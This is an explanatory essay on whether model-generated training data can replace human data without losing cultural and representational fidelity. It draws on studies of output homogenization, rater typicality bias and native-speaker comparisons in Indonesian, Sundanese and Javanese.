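# Can synthetic training data replace human data without losing cultural and representational fidelity?

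## What synthetic training data is and what it would have to preserve

Synthetic training data is text that a language model (the generator) has written, rewritten or translated and that developers use to train a model (the student model). *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) describes such text as a key component of today's datasets and links its rise to growing demand for data and a shortage of new, good human writing. It also reports a common worry that generated text may drift away from how people write. Besides grammar and facts, human text carries the customs, opinions and storytelling habits of whoever wrote it, and a student model has little chance to learn these if they are missing from its training data.

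Developers now use synthetic text at every stage of training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In instruction tuning, it trains on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. In preference tuning, it learns to produce answers that human or automatic raters score highly.

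### The main forms

The simplest form is translation. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes Sangraha, a collection for Indian languages that includes machine-translated English Wikimedia text. A Hindi article produced this way uses Hindi words and script, but an English-language contributor chose the subject and decided what needed explaining. Adaptation also changes cultural details. For example, the generator might turn a Thanksgiving dinner into a Diwali dinner and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

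Rephrasing rewrites a web page in the same language. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a small model, Mistral-Instruct-7B, to rewrite pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The same model also wrote textbook chapters of about 450 tokens each. Rephrasing might turn a rambling forum post about a bicycle chain into a tidy paragraph, or into a question with its answer. It would keep the advice but probably lose much of the writer's voice.

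When a model writes new instructions and answers, there may be no human original. Stanford's Alpaca model, for example, learned from instructions that its developers drew from GPT-3.5 (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*). A typical item might be "Write a toast for my sister's wedding", followed by a toast, though no real person had asked for one.

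Automatic preference ratings replace the human judge. Given two toasts, a model picks the better one, and the student learns to write more like the winner. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles and then revises them. Ziems and colleagues point out that this moves decisions from many contributors to the judging model and the people who prompt it. They add that Anthropic's original 2022 list drew on Western liberal-democratic sources.

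Developers can also simulate people by telling the generator to answer as, say, a 62-year-old farmer and collecting the resulting dialogues or ratings. These outputs replace testimony from real people, so they have to meet a higher standard than synthetic text that only replaces people's prose.

### Why developers use it, and how much

The usual reasons for using synthetic data are scarcity, cost and privacy. Filtering can discard as much as 90% of the raw text in Common Crawl, according to Ziems and colleagues, and generated text helps to fill the gap. Worked examples in mathematics are expensive to commission from people. Hospital notes are sensitive, and a generator can imitate their statistical patterns without copying a patient's record, though it may still leak private information from its training data.

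Some developers already use synthetic text as a major part of their pretraining data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports pretraining four open models on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic (roughly 45%). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes generating more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for another open model, which trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rephrased web text and about 1 trillion were multilingual. Few developers disclose how much synthetic data they use, so these two reports cannot establish an industry average.

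The K2 Team did not check most of this material for correctness. They argue that a solution with one false step still contains thousands of useful tokens, so the error amounts to ordinary noise. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, but it works less well for culture because the argument depends on errors being scattered. If a generator leaves out the same custom every time, adding more of its text will not correct the omission.

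### What "replace" can mean

Developers who say that synthetic data can replace human data usually mean that a model trained on it does as well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The evidence for this claim is favourable. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a series of training runs in which the synthetic share rose from 10% to 90% while the total stayed at 21 billion tokens, and every mixture beat a baseline of ordinary web text. But even the most synthetic mixture took a tenth of its text from the web, and a benchmark average covers only what its designers thought to ask. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, add the familiar objection that a measure loses its value once people start to aim at it.

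A stricter meaning is equal statistical distribution, where features of the text occur as often in the generated set as in the human one. Whether a set meets this standard depends on which features researchers measure. Lago and colleagues compare how easily a student model learns each example. The K2 Team compress their corpora, because repetitive text shrinks more, and find that their final synthetic sets closely match natural web and code data in compressibility. Neither method measures which people the text is about.

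Representational fidelity is how well a dataset preserves the presence, proportions and internal variety of the groups in the population it represents. Cultural fidelity is how well it preserves the knowledge, practices, values and ways of telling stories that members of a culture would recognise as theirs.

Synthetic data can succeed as a replacement by test scores and still lose cultural knowledge. Suppose that people have written 1,000 descriptions of weddings, 50 of them about a regional rite, and that a generator produces another 1,000 to replace them. A test of 100 questions about weddings includes five on the rite. A model trained on the human text answers 86 of the 95 general questions and four of the five on the rite correctly, for a total of 90. A model trained on the generated text answers 91 of the general questions correctly and none on the rite, for a total of 91.

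Now count the descriptions. The generated set contains two of the rite, where the human set had 50. A standard measure of the gap between two distributions, total variation distance, takes half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

½ (|0.950 − 0.998| + |0.050 − 0.002|) = 0.048

On this scale, 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, so 0.048 is a small overall difference, even though the rite's share has fallen by 96%. A summary figure makes such a loss easy to overlook. The rite is in the tail of the distribution, among the rare items, as is much minority language and practice. Losses there can grow when later models train on earlier models' output.

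The developer can correct the count by requesting exactly 50 descriptions of the rite and still lose representational fidelity. Suppose the human accounts came from brides, musicians and disapproving uncles in several villages that perform the rite differently. If the 50 new texts all describe one village's version from the viewpoint of a delighted young couple, the proportion is right but the variety among the accounts is lost.

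Even if the developer also specifies the villages and the speakers, so that every count matches, the texts may still present the rite as a colourful interlude in a love story. The people who practise it describe it as a settlement between two households, and they would not recognise the wedding in those texts as theirs.

### How researchers make culture measurable

That last failure is the hardest to detect because doing so requires some account of what a culture is, and researchers have mostly worked without one. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) surveyed 90 papers on culture and language models and found none that attempted an explicit definition of culture. The papers instead used proxies, meaning countable things that vary roughly with culture.

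Nationality is the most convenient of these. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 benchmarks and criticises some of them, including one that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Borders divide some communities and group others together, and a national average necessarily hides a regional rite.

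Language is even easier to detect automatically, but Arabic alone does not distinguish Egypt from Morocco. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used clues in web addresses to add regions to a collection of 30.9 billion web documents sorted mainly by language, but could assign a region to only about a quarter of them. Even those labels are weak evidence. The paper gives the example of an Egyptian recipe in Arabic that sits on French servers under a .com address.

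A cultural marker is a word that signals a culture by naming something concrete, such as a food, a piece of clothing or a landmark. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 378 papers, finds that research combining text and images covers such visible things well, and recommends more work on gestures, the interpretation of tone and understanding across dialects. Markers are also easy to fake, because a generator can name the right dish and get everything else about the meal wrong.

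Values seem to be a deeper measure of culture, and surveys such as the World Values Survey supply numbers to compare. But these surveys reduce a moral judgement to a point on a scale, and a benchmark that takes the majority answer as correct treats disagreement as error. One remedy is to let people say what matters to them. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) draws on open-ended answers from a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries. This removes the preset value dimensions but still makes comparisons by country.

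AlKhamissi and colleagues sort benchmarks by how they frame culture, and Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used that scheme to label training data. Their examples make it easier to grasp:

| Framing | Example prompt | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Explain the importance of the festival Baisakh Purnima | How people use, alter or ignore the custom |
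| Preference | A British user regrets the vote for Brexit and asks for a view | Disagreement and change within the group |
| Dynamics | A shy traveller asks how to approach Americans | The history and power relations behind the encounter, when designers strip the context |
| Bias | Two people with different names are at a courthouse; who abstains from drugs? | Everything about a group except the stereotype |

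Most of the prominent benchmarks focus on knowledge and preference. AlKhamissi and colleagues want more attention to dynamics, or culture as something people do with each other in a particular setting. They borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's idea of "thick description", which explains what an act means to those involved as well as what happened. Thick description comes closest to cultural fidelity but is also the hardest to score at scale.

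People do not agree well on which texts are cultural. When three annotators labelled the same items for Sahu and colleagues, their agreement across languages ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 on the cultural label and from 0.47 to 0.94 on geographic location, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Stand-in measures therefore remain necessary, and *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) reasonably treats them as useful but partial. A good score on one measure is evidence about that measure only.

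### The human text it would replace

Human data itself represents humanity poorly. Large web crawls lean heavily towards English, and an active minority writes most of the web. Ziems and colleagues explain that this minority over-represents Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. Filtering makes the data even less representative. Filters that use Wikipedia as the standard for quality tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, and others remove minority dialects. The multilingual corpus mC4 nominally covers 101 languages, but it has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only a minute fraction of that in Javanese.

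Smaller, hand-made datasets are also skewed. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset for tuning models; 89.1% of its annotators identified as male, and their median age was 26.

The share of training data with cultural content depends heavily on who collects the data and for what purpose. Sahu and colleagues found cultural content in 65% of the pretraining web documents they sampled, 12% of the items in an instruction dataset, 18% in a preference dataset and under 1% in a dataset for teaching reasoning. The comparison is rough because they labelled whole documents in the web data but only the prompts in the other datasets. Much of the drop occurs because the later training stages favour mathematics and code. But the figure was 68% in the Aya Dataset, for which a multilingual community wrote new prompts.

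Data collected from people is no longer reliably written by people either. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who pay online workers for written answers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had seen answers they believed a model had written. Nine of the 155 people whose responses they analysed admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

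Synthetic data should therefore be compared with the human data a developer can actually get. For English, that stock is enormous and varied, so synthetic text has a high standard to meet. For a low-resource language, one with little digital text however many people speak it, the realistic alternative may be a few noisy web pages, and text that a model generates from local articles or people's own accounts could be an improvement. That text could still lack fidelity. If the regional rite accounts for 50 of every 1,000 weddings but only five of every 1,000 descriptions on the web, a generated set with 20 per 1,000 is better than the available human data but still leaves out more than half of the descriptions of the rite it should contain.

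## Why models write within a narrower range than people

Models write within a narrower range than the text they learned from, which adds to the skew they inherit from the web. Part of the narrowing comes from how software chooses words from a model's probabilities, but more of it comes from the tuning that makes a chatbot pleasant to use.

### Drawing words from a distribution

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a sampling program draws one of them. If the text so far is "The couple exchanged" and the model gives "rings" 60%, "garlands" 30% and "coins" 10%, plain sampling will pick "coins" about one time in ten.

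Developers often adjust these odds with a setting called temperature (T). The program raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the power is 2, and the probability of "coins" drops from 10% to about 2%. Close to 0, the program almost always writes "rings".

Top-p sampling instead keeps only the smallest set of likely words whose combined probability passes a threshold. Rings and garlands together have a probability of 90%, so with a threshold of 80% the program discards coins, and they will never appear however many texts the developer generates. The cut-off is useful because most of the unlikely words at any given point would be nonsense. But an account of an unfamiliar rite needs unlikely words in many places, and the cut-off applies at each one.

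These settings cannot fully explain the narrow range, because most of the experiments below used a temperature of 1 and a mild top-p threshold of 90% and still produced narrow output. *SimpleStrat*, a presentation on varied generation, gives the example of a model that played "rock" 99 times out of 100 in rock paper scissors. When a model's probabilities are that lopsided, sampling from them faithfully produces equally lopsided output.

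### Raters prefer familiar text

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared models' writing with the human text the models had probably learned from. They took ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books, had models write up to ten more, and used a classifier to label each review positive or negative. Practically all the human reviews were positive for 2.8% of the books. The share of books with practically all positive reviews was 5.9% for the base model Llama-2, which had only been pretrained. It rose to 44.7% for Vicuna, a version tuned on example answers, and to 82.1% for Llama-2-chat, a version with preference tuning. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it was 100%.

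These models are old, but the comparison is useful because three of them share a base model whose range was close to people's. Narrowing can also be welcome. In the same study, the models' solutions to programming problems used fewer different algorithms than people's and were more than twice as likely to be correct.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the effect to the people who supply the ratings. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met before, and that they take easily read text to be truer and better. Raters with this habit will score a typical answer slightly above an unusual one of equal merit. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer y as

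reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of the answer under the original model, before preference tuning, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for the typical. Preference tuning looks for the distribution with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the solution is a standard result, in which ∝ means "in proportion to":

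tuned(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

Putting the first line into the second turns the bonus for typicality into an extra power of p:

tuned(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β)

The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so it cancels when comparing them. That leaves the original distribution raised to a power that is above 1 whenever α is above 0.

If the three wedding customs, at 60%, 30% and 10%, are equally good answers and α equals β, the power is 2 and each share is squared. This gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives new shares of about 78%, 20% and 2%. The coins, the 10% custom, fall from about 100 appearances in 1,000 texts to about 22, even though no rater called them wrong or dull. The sharpening can repeat if later models train on those texts.

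To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same request, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. This is good evidence for the direction of the bias but weaker evidence for its size. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so raters may have had sound reasons for some of the preference. The estimates also use the average probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they do not give the power for any actual model.

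Instruction tuning also narrows a model's range. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the poems of an open model, Tulu 3, were at different stages of training, on a scale with a maximum of 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, falling to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning. Most of the loss came before preference tuning, so typicality bias in raters' preferences cannot explain that part. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such losses to overfitting and rigid chat templates.

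Instruction tuning does not have to narrow a model's range. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models' output varies more than the data it should match, and that fine-tuning on examples can correct both too much variation and too little (usually called "mode collapse"). The result depends on the model and the dataset.

### Different models, similar answers

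Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give reasons to expect that mixing several models would do little to offset the narrowness of one. They took 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked a chatbot, and had each of more than 70 models answer every request 50 times. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

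When Jiang and colleagues had one model answer the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. For each request, the researchers also took the 50 most similar answers from a pool of 25 models, and these came from about eight models on average. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to advertise the same iPhone case.

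*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores need a better baseline, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller.

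Jiang and colleagues had also collected no human answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and without human answers we cannot tell whether 80% is too high.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open models 390 requests in 13 languages, taken from a later release of the OpenAssistant data. Most of the requests had about three human answers to compare with the models' answers.

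| Two answers to the same request, from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

On these figures, switching models closes roughly half of the gap between one model and a group of people (0.107 out of 0.200). The true gain is probably smaller, because the smallest models broke down into gibberish outside English, and the measure counts gibberish as variety. The human figure may be too low, because the original OpenAssistant volunteers were mostly young men, and a broader group would presumably have differed more.

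The gap in variety between people and models was larger in languages a model knew better, as measured by a translation test. Basque, the only low-resource language in the set, had the smallest gap, and different models varied more than people did in it. This is a correlation, and 10 of the 13 languages are European. Still, it suggests that improving models for small languages will not increase variety and may reduce it.

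The narrowing is hard to notice when reading one text at a time. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle personal data. A typical generated answer covered four themes and a typical human answer only one, so each generated answer looked richer. But as a set, the generated answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535, against 0.347 for the human answers. They also underrepresented the people who wanted their data deleted, with only 11.1% asking for this, compared with 29.6% of the human answers.

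### Which ideas disappear

A similarity score measures how much a model's answers have narrowed, but not which topics are missing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for the missing topics by comparing base and tuned models from eight families. They wrote 64 versions of a question about the best way to deal with climate change and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. Base models tend to ramble, which can look like variety, so the researchers extracted only the relevant key terms and sorted them into 48 topics.

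Tuning made models much more likely to mention renewable energy. The odds of a mention were about 45 times higher for the large tuned models than for the smaller base models. In terms of probability, if a base model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, that increase in odds would bring the figure to about 92%. Tuned models mentioned social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less often. Fast commercial models from early 2026 mostly followed the same pattern, although nuclear power became more common again.

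The results were similar for poverty and homelessness. Tuned models mentioned universal basic income and retraining more often, and reform of landlords and pensions less often.

The wording of the questions probably exaggerates the effect, because asking for the best solution in one sentence leaves room for only one or two ideas. But the base models received the same wording and still gave a wider range of answers. For anyone who plans to mix generators, the topics that tuning favours matter more than how much it narrows the range. If tuning pushes eight model families towards the same topics, a mixture of them will have much the same gaps as each one alone.

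### Remedies and their costs

Developers can try to recover some of the variety when they generate text, without retraining the model.

| Remedy | Measured gain | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Some extra variety; Wu and colleagues still found a large gap from people | At 1.5 with no top-p cut-off, only 51% of Llama-2-chat's reviews were usable |
| Personas | Share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1% for Llama-2-chat | People's figure was 2.8%; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed above 97% |
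| Brainstorming before answering | Peter and colleagues found renewable energy less dominant | Alternative economic systems stayed close to zero, and clean transport became rarer |
| Several answers with probabilities | Zhang and colleagues measured 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety in creative writing | Lower quality, mainly in smaller models |

By the formula above, a temperature of 2 should exactly undo a power of 2. But it would also halve the weight of quality in the exponent, which would allow more bad answers. In practice, temperature also acts on single tokens, so it makes grammar more random along with the choice of custom. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, reviews earlier work and concludes that higher temperatures add more incoherence than novelty. The test behind the 51% in the table may be slightly too strict, since Wu and colleagues rejected any text to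 which a model gave too low a probability, and some of it may only have been unusual.

The last remedy in the table is Verbalized Sampling, the technique Zhang and colleagues named their paper after. The user asks the model for, say, five answers, each with its probability, and can require every probability to be below 10%. The reasoning is that a tuned model gives the most typical response to each kind of request. If asked for a joke, it tells a very familiar one, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a range that should resemble the one from pretraining. With this prompt, Tulu 3 kept 66.8% of its base model's variety after preference tuning, compared with 23.8% with a direct request.

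Verbalized Sampling may increase diversity more by asking for a list of answers than by asking for their probabilities. When people rated the difference between two jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, jokes from direct requests scored 1.83, those from a plain request for five jokes 2.93, and those from Verbalized Sampling 3.01. The probabilities helped more with poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many valid answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

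Variety of this kind can make synthetic data more useful. Zhang and colleagues trained small student models on 1,000 generated mathematics questions. Without this training, the models averaged 32.8% across three tests. Training on the narrower set of questions from direct requests lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions from the best version of Verbalized Sampling raised it to 37.5%.

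Zhang and colleagues judge their method partly by how closely its output matches the pretraining text. When they asked for US states, direct requests kept returning California and Texas, while the new prompt gave frequencies close to those in a large web corpus. Even a prompt that worked perfectly would therefore only restore the proportions of the web, where a regional rite may already be far too rare. Scale is another problem, because a training set needs thousands of texts, and *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* notes that methods for varying a handful of answers start to repeat themselves in longer searches.

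Other remedies change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours rare but highly rated answers during preference tuning, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid answers to the same request. These address the cause more directly, but they need a person or an automatic rater to recognise a good rare answer, and automatic raters do this unreliably. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each item and found that automatic scores matched them less well when people considered the answers about equally good, which is also when typicality decides the outcome.

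### Is the prompt to blame?

All these results could be due to prompts that don't ask for anything unusual. The request "Write a metaphor about time" allows a river, and a developer who wants something else could ask for it. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with five rewordings across 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to think of what most models would write and then do something different.

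The rewordings increased variety as measured by embeddings, and under the strongest prompts the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance. That count is also uncertain because the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

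The objection is partly right, because a tuned model can still produce many of the rarer answers, and a better prompt brings some of them out. But it does not explain why the base models in the studies by Wu and Peter and their colleagues varied more than the tuned ones on identical prompts, or why Davey and colleagues' human volunteers, given the same bare requests as the models, differed more from each other than the models did. People answer differently without a detailed prompt because they have lived different lives. A developer who uses a model in their place has to write those differences into the prompt, and can only include the customs and opinions he or she already knows about.

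## Test questions and short stories by models and by native speakers

Synthetic data is most likely to leave out customs the developer does not know about when it is in a language the developer does not speak. The developer can translate existing text, adapt it, or have a model write new text in the target language (direct generation). Alternatively, they can pay native speakers to write it.

Translation is easy to scale and still common, although it can produce stilted sentences that follow the grammar of the original. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) used Google Translate to put generated children's stories into ten more languages, and warns that the results may lack natural idiom. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* also uses translation for ten smaller languages, and has not yet established whether its automatic quality scores agree with native speakers'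 judgments. Two studies of Indonesian languages allow a better comparison because native speakers and models wrote the same kind of text on the same list of topics.

### Questions in Indonesian and Sundanese

For *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) produced about 9,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday life. Half were in Indonesian, the national language, and half in Sundanese, a low-resource language with 34 million speakers, mostly in West Java.

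The adapted questions came from CommonsenseQA, an English dataset whose questions assume an American setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo voted on whether things such as snow exist in Indonesia or West Java. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote about 2,000 questions that failed this check or contained a foreign name or place. Google Translate produced the Sundanese versions from the Indonesian ones, because GPT-4 Turbo had made errors in 90% of a trial batch when adapting questions directly into Sundanese. For example, it had replaced the bald eagle with the Javan hawk-eagle, a real bird, in Indonesian, but with an invented "garuda puspa", or eagle flower, in Sundanese.

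For direct generation, GPT-4 Turbo started instead from a list of 150 concepts in each of five categories (food, places, culture, history and activities). It received up to five concepts at a time and wrote a question, five options and an answer for each. Twelve native speakers, six for each language, wrote 1,500 questions per language from the same list. Other annotators answered their questions, and reviewers sent back faulty ones. The work cost a little over $3,000, or about a dollar per question.

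The adapted concepts looked good when judged individually. In a sample of 158 questions, 96% of the Indonesian concepts were real and relevant, though most, such as "grape" and "tower", needed only translation. GPT-4 Turbo found an acceptable replacement for 16 of the 19 concepts that needed one. It replaced snow with volcanic ashfall, which also falls from the sky and covers the ground. But ashfall is a hazard, and a question written about snow may make little sense when it is about ash.

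The replacements looked worse as a set because the model chose the komodo dragon so often, though it is a correct Indonesian animal in any single question. A beaver became a komodo, for example. Many English concepts have no Indonesian equivalent, and the model seems to have fallen back on the country's most famous animal. Komodo dragons live on a few small islands more than 1,000 kilometres from West Java, so they are hardly part of daily life for Sundanese speakers.

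Putri and colleagues then checked the language of the 158 adapted questions and 300 directly generated ones, counting even a typing error as a failure.

| Share without any error | Indonesian questions | Sundanese questions | Indonesian options | Sundanese options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from English | 75% | 15% | 63% | 39% |
| Generated directly | 69% | 51% | 93% | 59% |

For Indonesian questions, adaptation's small lead over direct generation could be due to chance. It also depends on the strict rule, because 17% of the directly generated questions failed only because of typing or punctuation errors, compared with 4% of the adapted ones. If those questions count as passing, direct generation leads 86% to 79%.

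The gap in Sundanese is too large to explain this way. Translation errors alone spoiled 41% of the adapted questions. This mostly reflects the quality of Google Translate in late 2023, so a better translation system could change the result. With direct generation, 32% of the Sundanese answer options were in the wrong language, usually Indonesian, which is related to Sundanese. A student model trained on such text would learn to mix Indonesian into its Sundanese.

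### General and local questions

The native speakers' questions differed from GPT-4 Turbo's in content as well as grammar. These pairs each started from the same concept:

| Concept | GPT-4 Turbo's question | A native speaker's question |
|---|---|---|
| Crackers | What are crackers usually made of? | What are *rambak* crackers made of? |
| Harvest | What do people usually do when harvest season comes? | What do villagers do after a successful harvest? |
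| Mountain | Where are mountains usually found? | Which mountain is Indonesia's highest? |
| Era | Which era followed the Cold War? | How long did Indonesia's New Order last? |

*Rambak* crackers are made of animal skin, which someone unfamiliar with them is unlikely to guess. The answer to the generated harvest question is that people pick the crops, while the answer to the human-written one is that they hold a *syukuran*, a communal thanksgiving. Putri and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and don't report how many questions in each set were local, so we know the direction of the difference better than its size.

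The comparison was also slightly unfair to the model. GPT-4 Turbo was prompted for a common-sense question in the given language that contained the concept, but not for anything local. Annotators were instructed to prioritize daily life and Indonesian or Sundanese culture, and to draw on their own backgrounds. Some still wrote general questions at first, including one about the most famous type of restaurant in the world, and reviewers had these corrected. Part of the human set's depth therefore came from instructions and review that the model did not get.

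However, a person had chosen the concepts for their relevance to Indonesia. Without that list, GPT-4 Turbo would probably have repeated a few topics, as tuned models tend to do.

The model could also recognize correct answers about Indonesia that it did not produce on its own. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 90% on 100 of the native speakers' Indonesian questions when given the answer options, but 75% without them. Guessing from the options explains some of the difference, but most of the wrong free answers were too general. For example, when asked in Indonesian which dishes people eat with chopsticks, it listed Japanese, Korean and Chinese food and left out *mie ayam*, the chicken noodles that many Indonesians eat with them.

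The difference in vocabulary is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were more human questions and a larger text has more distinct words whoever writes it. The 2,997 human questions contained 8,596 distinct words, 29% more than the 6,677 in the 2,246 directly generated questions. If questions in both sets were equally long and vocabulary grows with the 0.6 power of text length, which is a plausible rate, the human set would have about 19% more distinct words because of its size alone. That would leave a real difference of only about 8%.

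The overlap figures have the same flaw. About 65% of the model's distinct words also appeared in the human set, while only 40% of the human words appeared in the model's. These percentages imply that the human vocabulary was 65% larger than the model's, which contradicts the word counts, so the overlap figures are weak evidence.

### Stories in Javanese and Sundanese

*Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (Pranida, Genadi and Koto, 2025) compares very short stories in Sundanese and Javanese. Both languages are low-resource, although Javanese has over 80 million speakers. Each story has four sentences, followed by one ending that makes sense and one that does not.

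Six models each wrote 1,000 stories in Javanese and 1,000 in Sundanese. Each prompt contained one of 12 topics, such as weddings, farming or death, along with five example stories and an instruction to include Javanese or Sundanese cultural values. Native speakers wrote 600 stories per language on the same topics. A second native speaker then tried to pick the right ending for each of these stories, and the researchers dropped any story where the speaker picked the wrong one, which left 595 in Sundanese and 529 in Javanese. For comparison, the researchers translated 500 Indonesian stories with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the language and replaced names, buildings and foods with local ones.

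Two native speakers then rated 50 stories from each source in each language. Both raters had to say yes for a story to count as culturally relevant or for its endings to count as valid.

| Source | Relevant, Sundanese | Relevant, Javanese | Valid endings, Sundanese | Valid endings, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 68% | 80% | 96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 74% | 86% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 44% | 56% | 54% |
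| Native speakers | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Edited translation | 14% | 18% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o and Claude did as well as native speakers on relevance. In Javanese, GPT-4o led native speakers by one story, 34 out of 50 against 33. With samples this small, the true difference could be almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

Surprisingly, a third of the stories by Javanese speakers about Javanese customs failed the test of relevance. The raters often disagreed, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.23 out of 1 in Javanese and 0.49 in Sundanese. A story needed two yeses to pass, so disagreement lowered all the scores.

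The models did worse on endings. One in five of GPT-4o's Sundanese stories had a "right" ending that did not follow or a "wrong" one that was not clearly wrong. The human stories had no such faults, partly because an earlier check had already removed ambiguous ones. For fluency, the human stories scored 5.0 out of 5 in both languages, while GPT-4o's scored 4.2 in Sundanese and 4.5 in Javanese.

Edited translation scored very low on relevance, partly because of its topics. The Indonesian originals were about everyday events, whereas the models and the native writers were told to write about traditional topics. A translated Indonesian story about a wedding rite would presumably have scored better. But translating a dataset keeps its topics, and replacing the names and foods did not make up for that here.

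The vocabulary counts for the stories are more informative than those for the questions, because this time the human sets were smaller than GPT-4o's. Native speakers used 4,693 distinct words in 594 Sundanese stories, while GPT-4o used 3,444 in 1,000. In Javanese, native speakers used 3,497 in 529 stories, and GPT-4o used 3,073 in 1,000.

Within a short stretch of text, though, GPT-4o's wording was about as varied as people's. The share of distinct words in a sliding window was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for people in Sundanese, and 0.80 for both in Javanese. The thousand generated stories kept using the same words, even though each story was not repetitive by itself. "Pak Budi" (Mr Budi) was the most common pair of words in the models' output. The models also used hardly any titles besides *Pak* and *Bu*, although Javanese has elaborate speech levels that mark rank.

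A large vocabulary does not guarantee good text. Mixtral, an older open model, used 4,584 distinct words in Sundanese, more than any other model, but 16 of its 100 most frequent words were loanwords and only 4% of its stories were relevant.

### What a yes-or-no rating leaves out

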